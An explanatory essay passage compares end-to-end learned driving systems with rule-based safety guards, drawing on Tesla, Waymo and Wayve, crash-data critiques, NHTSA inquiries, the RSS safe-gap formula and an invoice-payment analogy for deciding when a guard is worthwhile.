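Even if the rules carry probabilities, somebody still has to write them. The invoice company could instead train one model to decide which invoices to pay. It could also keep a few rules alongside that model that can only stop a payment. Makers of self-driving cars have argued about this choice for years, so most of the evidence comes from driving.

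### What end-to-end training changes

In a modular driving system, engineers train a detector to label objects, and a separate planner acts on the labels. During training, the detector gets the same penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle whether the person is crossing the road or standing far behind the car, even though only the first mistake is likely to cause a crash.

In end-to-end training, the planner receives the detector's internal features instead of a single label. These features can show that something is moving sideways even if no label fits it. Training compares the planned path with a human driver's, calculates how much each part of the network contributed to the difference, and adjusts every part accordingly. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, wrote that these corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Teslarati. Training therefore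 penalizes a mistake about a pedestrian crossing the road much more than the same mistake about a distant one.

UniAD, a research system from 2023, combines the two designs. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes it as one network with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, which exchange features and train jointly. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the idea is to design each earlier task according to how much it helps planning.

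Some of those tasks may be unnecessary. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) compares UniAD with a simpler model that needs neither UniAD's modules nor hand-labelled 3D objects. When planning three seconds ahead, UniAD had a collision rate of 0.71 percent and the simpler model 0.43 percent. The simpler model also ran 3.4 times as fast. But this was an *open-loop* test, which checks plans against recorded traffic, so a bad plan never changes what the cameras record next. Ross and Bagnell's work on compounding errors shows why good results in such a test don't guarantee good driving.

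*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested variants of UniAD in a *closed loop*, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Higher scores are better.

| Version of UniAD | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original | 45.1 |
| Plans a path and picks a speed class | 43.0 |
| Plans separate points for path and timing | 56.4 |
| Scores speeds on several criteria, with the old planning stage | 40.5 |
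| Scores speeds on several criteria, with a new planning stage | 59.4 |

The old planning stage compresses everything about the scene into one internal list of numbers, while the new one keeps a separate list for each criterion. This change alone raised the score from 40.5 to 59.4. So a learned system can also lose information between its stages, as a program does when it reduces a score to "true". These results come from the paper that proposed the new design, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Because every version in these experiments is a learned planner, the results don't show whether learned planners drive better than hand-written ones.

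### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

Tesla has gone furthest in removing rules. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a single network that takes video from eight cameras and data such as the car's speed and route, and outputs steering and acceleration. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy says Tesla previously used a modular design because it was "so much easier to debug", but found human values very hard to write down as code.

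Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, also trains one model for the whole driving task. It argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company.

Waymo uses learned models to drive but checks the paths they propose against rules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights as "modular spaghetti", and prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its main model exchange features and train end to end. They also output objects and road layouts in a form that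 other software can check. A separate validation layer then compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, justifies the extra work by saying that even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road can't "hit refresh".

Even Tesla hasn't removed every rule. For example, if a driver ignores a series of warnings to pay attention, the car slows to a stop. The companies broadly agree that learning should replace most rules between the sensors and the planned path, but they differ more over what should check that path.

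### Crash figures and investigations

Waymo claims that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval, reports that cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, have 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These are the companies' own figures, and comparing them can't settle the dispute about rules because the systems differ in many other ways.

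| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Detailed maps | No | Yes |
| Person supervising in the car | Yes | No |
| Where it drives | Wherever owners use it in approved countries | Cities that Waymo serves |

Tesla acknowledges that its figures don't account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, which could greatly affect the comparison. Suppose there is one crash per million miles in good weather and three in bad weather, whether or not FSD is on. If 90 percent of FSD miles but only half of manual miles are in good weather, FSD will have 1.2 crashes per million miles and manual driving will have 2. FSD would then appear 40 percent safer even though it prevented no crashes. Tesla's comparison also measures FSD together with a supervising driver, who may prevent crashes that the software would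 have caused.

Comparisons with the average US car are even weaker. Tesla estimated separate rates for motorways and other roads by applying the proportions from its own manually driven fleet to national data. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that none of Tesla's headline claims "stand up to scrutiny", noting among other things that the average US car is more than 12 years old. Senator Markey's office (2026) also calls the analysis weak and misleading in a June letter that cites a Reuters investigation.

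In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 58 incidents with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) are that cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

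A rule against entering a junction on red would not have prevented all of these incidents. Some drivers complained that the car had displayed the wrong colour, in which case the rule would probably have received the wrong colour too. The rule might have helped where the car stopped at the red light and then drove on, provided the software still detected the light correctly.

Tesla usually answers that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Many drivers involved in accidents said they had no warning. Tesla is relying on the same kind of human safeguard that failed in Tempe.

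None of these investigations measures how often a system with more rules would have failed under the same conditions. Public data may not show what caused a crash either. A record that the software was engaged doesn't by itself show that it was at fault, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn.

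### The case for rules

A rule is easy to read and change. Uber, for example, removed its braking delay after the Tempe crash. Changing such a rule may take a day, but finding out the effects can take much longer because they depend on the model's predictions. An engineer could see from Uber's code that the software treated "other" objects as stationary, but not how often the model would label a pedestrian "other".

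Laws also set out what a car must do. Tesla is asking for exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, because it considers its network "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". One exemption would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to keep up with traffic. Tesla examined 708 random European samples in which the car did this and found that in 98 percent of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. Driving this way may be safe, but it does not comply with a speed limit. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The evidence for the allegation so far is three links to videos.

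This is a good argument for hard limits on behaviour, but not for writing the whole driving system as rules. The law regulates what a car does on the road, and a learned system could obey a speed limit in every test. A separate speed rule would make compliance easier to demonstrate, provided the car reads the signs correctly.

The third argument is that faults in a learned system are hard to locate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that when the parts of a model train together, it may be unclear which part is responsible for a result. Intermediate outputs help. In one example from *ExpertAD* (2025), UniAD fails to detect a traffic officer on the right and the car drifts towards the officer, so an engineer at least knows to check detection first.

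Elluswamy answers that engineers can attach *probes* to an end-to-end network to extract a 3D view of the scene or a written explanation of an action. Tesla also replays past failures in a learned simulator to see whether a new version avoids them. These methods make "black box" too strong a description. But a probe that finds a pedestrian in the network's features doesn't show that the planner used that information.

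### The case against them

Rules multiply because their exceptions interact. In an example from Elluswamy, a car approaching a large puddle has one rule to avoid puddles and another to stay out of the oncoming lane. Programmers could let the car enter that lane when it is empty, but they would then need more rules for when a bend or a parked lorry hides the traffic. Mr Holmes's burglar alarm posed the same problem, because the effect of one fact depended on several others.

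Elluswamy also argues that modules pass on too little of what the sensors record, especially about uncertainty. In his videos, one Tesla waits for chickens to cross the road, while another drives around geese standing still. Small movements of the birds distinguish the two cases, and he jokes that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector". The repeated relabelling of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a much more serious example of the same loss of information.

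These are strong arguments against using rules to make ordinary driving decisions, but they are weaker against a rule that only forbids certain outcomes. Such a rule only has to block a move into the oncoming lane when an approaching car is too close, or when the sensors don't cover enough of the road ahead to rule that out. It doesn't have to judge whether avoiding a puddle justifies the move.

Replacing rules with learning also takes a lot of data. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's network compresses about two billion pieces of input into two numbers, for steering and acceleration, and it can easily learn coincidences instead of causes. Tesla counters this by selecting rare events from a fleet that can produce 500 years of driving data a day. The invoice company receives about 100 duplicates a month, so a model trained only on its payment decisions would see few examples of what to refuse.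 Cost and delay matter too. An engineer who worked on the carmaker Rivian's system writes in The Signal Path's *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines* that going directly to an end-to-end design would have risked major delays.

### Rules that can only make things safer

A *guard* is a rule that leaves ordinary decisions to the model but can move the system to a safer state. The rule that stops any invoice for more than ten times a supplier's usual amount is a guard, because it cannot approve a payment that the model has refused. Volvo's emergency braking, which prevented most of the collisions in simulations of the Tempe crash, is a guard for a human driver.

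Some systems have no state that is always safer. For example, stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous, so its guard has to choose between braking gently, braking hard and steering away. This makes the guard more complicated and gives it more ways to fail.

A guard should rely on direct measurements where possible. A *formal safety envelope* does this by calculating how much space a car needs to avoid a collision under stated assumptions. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of such rules in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A simplified version for following another car is:

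safe gap = v × t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car in front, and t is the time before the rear car starts to brake. The rear car can brake at a rate of at least b, and the front car at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car travels while braking. (Mobileye's version also allows for the rear car accelerating before it brakes.)

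With both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, t at half a second, b at 6 metres per second squared and B at 8, the safe gap is about 34 metres. The calculation uses distances and speeds but no label, so the result is the same whether the software classifies the object in front as a car or a lorry. The result does depend on the assumed braking rates. If worn tyres reduce b to 5, the safe gap is about 49 metres, and a car that keeps a gap of 34 metres may crash despite following the formula. The formula also doesn't cover a child hidden behind a parked van, which requires further assumptions about where people might appear.

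A guard must also fail independently of the model it checks. Tesla began switching from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, and added software to detect poor camera visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In some of them, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has moved the case to a more detailed stage and has not reached a final conclusion, but one would expect this pattern when a guard depends on the same sensors as the system it guards.

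Waymo has other sensors to fall back on, but its validation layer may share errors with its driving model in another way, because the layer uses AI and gets some of its signals for checking paths from the main model. Waymo's two posts don't include how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so needlessly, or how often it misses a dangerous path, so outsiders can't tell how independent it is of the driving model.

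### When a guard does more good than harm

A guard is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm of its false alarms:

D × c × H > A × F

D is the number of dangerous decisions the model makes over some period, c is the share the guard catches, and H is the harm prevented by each catch. A is the number of false alarms over the same period, and F is the harm each one does.

Suppose a driving model plans two dangerous manoeuvres per million kilometres. A braking guard catches 80 percent of them and prevents 200,000 euros of harm each time. Over the same distance, it also brakes needlessly 100 times, causing an average of 1,000 euros of harm each time because another car occasionally hits the one that braked. The guard therefore prevents 320,000 euros of harm per million kilometres and causes 100,000 euros of harm.

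If the guard shares the model's blind spots and catches only 20 percent of the dangerous manoeuvres, it prevents 80,000 euros of harm, less than it causes. A useful guard can also become harmful, without any change to its code, if the model improves. With a tenth as many dangerous manoeuvres, the original guard would prevent only 32,000 euros of harm, so engineers would have to cut its false alarms by more than two thirds to justify keeping it.

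Engineers can make false alarms less harmful. For example, a car can slow gently at the first sign of danger and brake hard only if the danger persists, rather than delay all emergency braking as Uber's did. In the invoice program, false alarms already cost little. If a needless delay costs 20 euros and a wrong payment costs 500, a guard is worth having if more than one in 26 of the invoices it stops would have been a wrong payment.

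### Learning rules that catch errors

People can't foresee every error that needs a guard, but a program can search past mistakes for patterns. Xi, Scaria and colleagues, in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, did this for models that use GPS tracks to guess whether someone is walking, cycling, driving, or taking a bus or train. Their method learns rules of this form:

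if the model predicts class i, and at least one warning condition for class i holds, the prediction is probably wrong

One kind of condition tests whether the speed exceeds a maximum taken from the training data. Another uses the output of a second model trained to recognise a single class. The method selects the conditions that catch the most errors without rejecting too many correct predictions.

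Xi and colleagues also prove how much a rule helps. Let P be the model's precision for a class, meaning the share of its predictions of that class that are right. If the rule flags a share s of these predictions, and a share c of its flags are justified, the precision of the remaining predictions is:

(P − (1 − c) × s) / (1 − s)

Suppose 75 percent of a model's "bus" predictions are right, and a rule flags 10 percent of them, of which nine in ten are wrong. Dropping the flagged predictions raises precision to 82 percent. If the model found 80 percent of all bus journeys before, it finds about 79 percent afterward. But if only a quarter of the flagged predictions were wrong, precision would stay at 75 percent, because the rule would be no better than flagging at random.

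In their tests, the rules found 98 percent of one model's errors and 78 percent of another's, and nearly all the labels they flagged were wrong. But when the program used rules to replace the flagged labels, the second model's overall accuracy rose only from 74.7 to 76.0 percent, and the first model's didn't change. Knowing that a label is wrong evidently isn't enough to find the right one. This matters less for a guard, which only has to pass the case to a person.

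The rules also helped when Xi and colleagues removed walking and driving from the training data and then tested the models on all five classes. Accuracy improved by 6 to 9 percent, depending on the model, even though the rules had no examples of the missing classes either. The results come from one public collection of GPS tracks, because labelled data from the intended application weren't available. A speed limit will also miss an unfamiliar vehicle that moves at an ordinary speed, such as a scooter that the model labels as a bicycle.

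### Testing a rule with a wrong input

A designer can test any rule, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it, by asking what it does when its input is wrong and whether anyone would notice.

| Rule | Wrong input | Result | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if all four guesses are "yes" | A stranger passes as a known supplier | The program pays the stranger | Perhaps nobody |
| Send unusually large invoices to a clerk | The amount is too high | A clerk checks a sound invoice | The clerk |
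| Send unusually large invoices to a clerk | The amount is too low | The guard does nothing | Perhaps nobody |
| Treat objects labelled "other" as stationary | The object is a person walking | The car drives on | The operator, if watching |

The second and third rows show that a guard's misses can go unnoticed even when its false alarms are obvious. A company that responds only to complaints about false alarms will therefore gradually weaken its guards.

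The invoice company can run this test on old invoices that it knows how to handle correctly. It could change "unknown supplier" to "known supplier" on 100 of them, then count how many the program pays and how many of those payments another rule or a clerk would catch. If most of the payments go through unnoticed, the company could require a second source for that guess, such as a bank account that matches the supplier's earlier payments.
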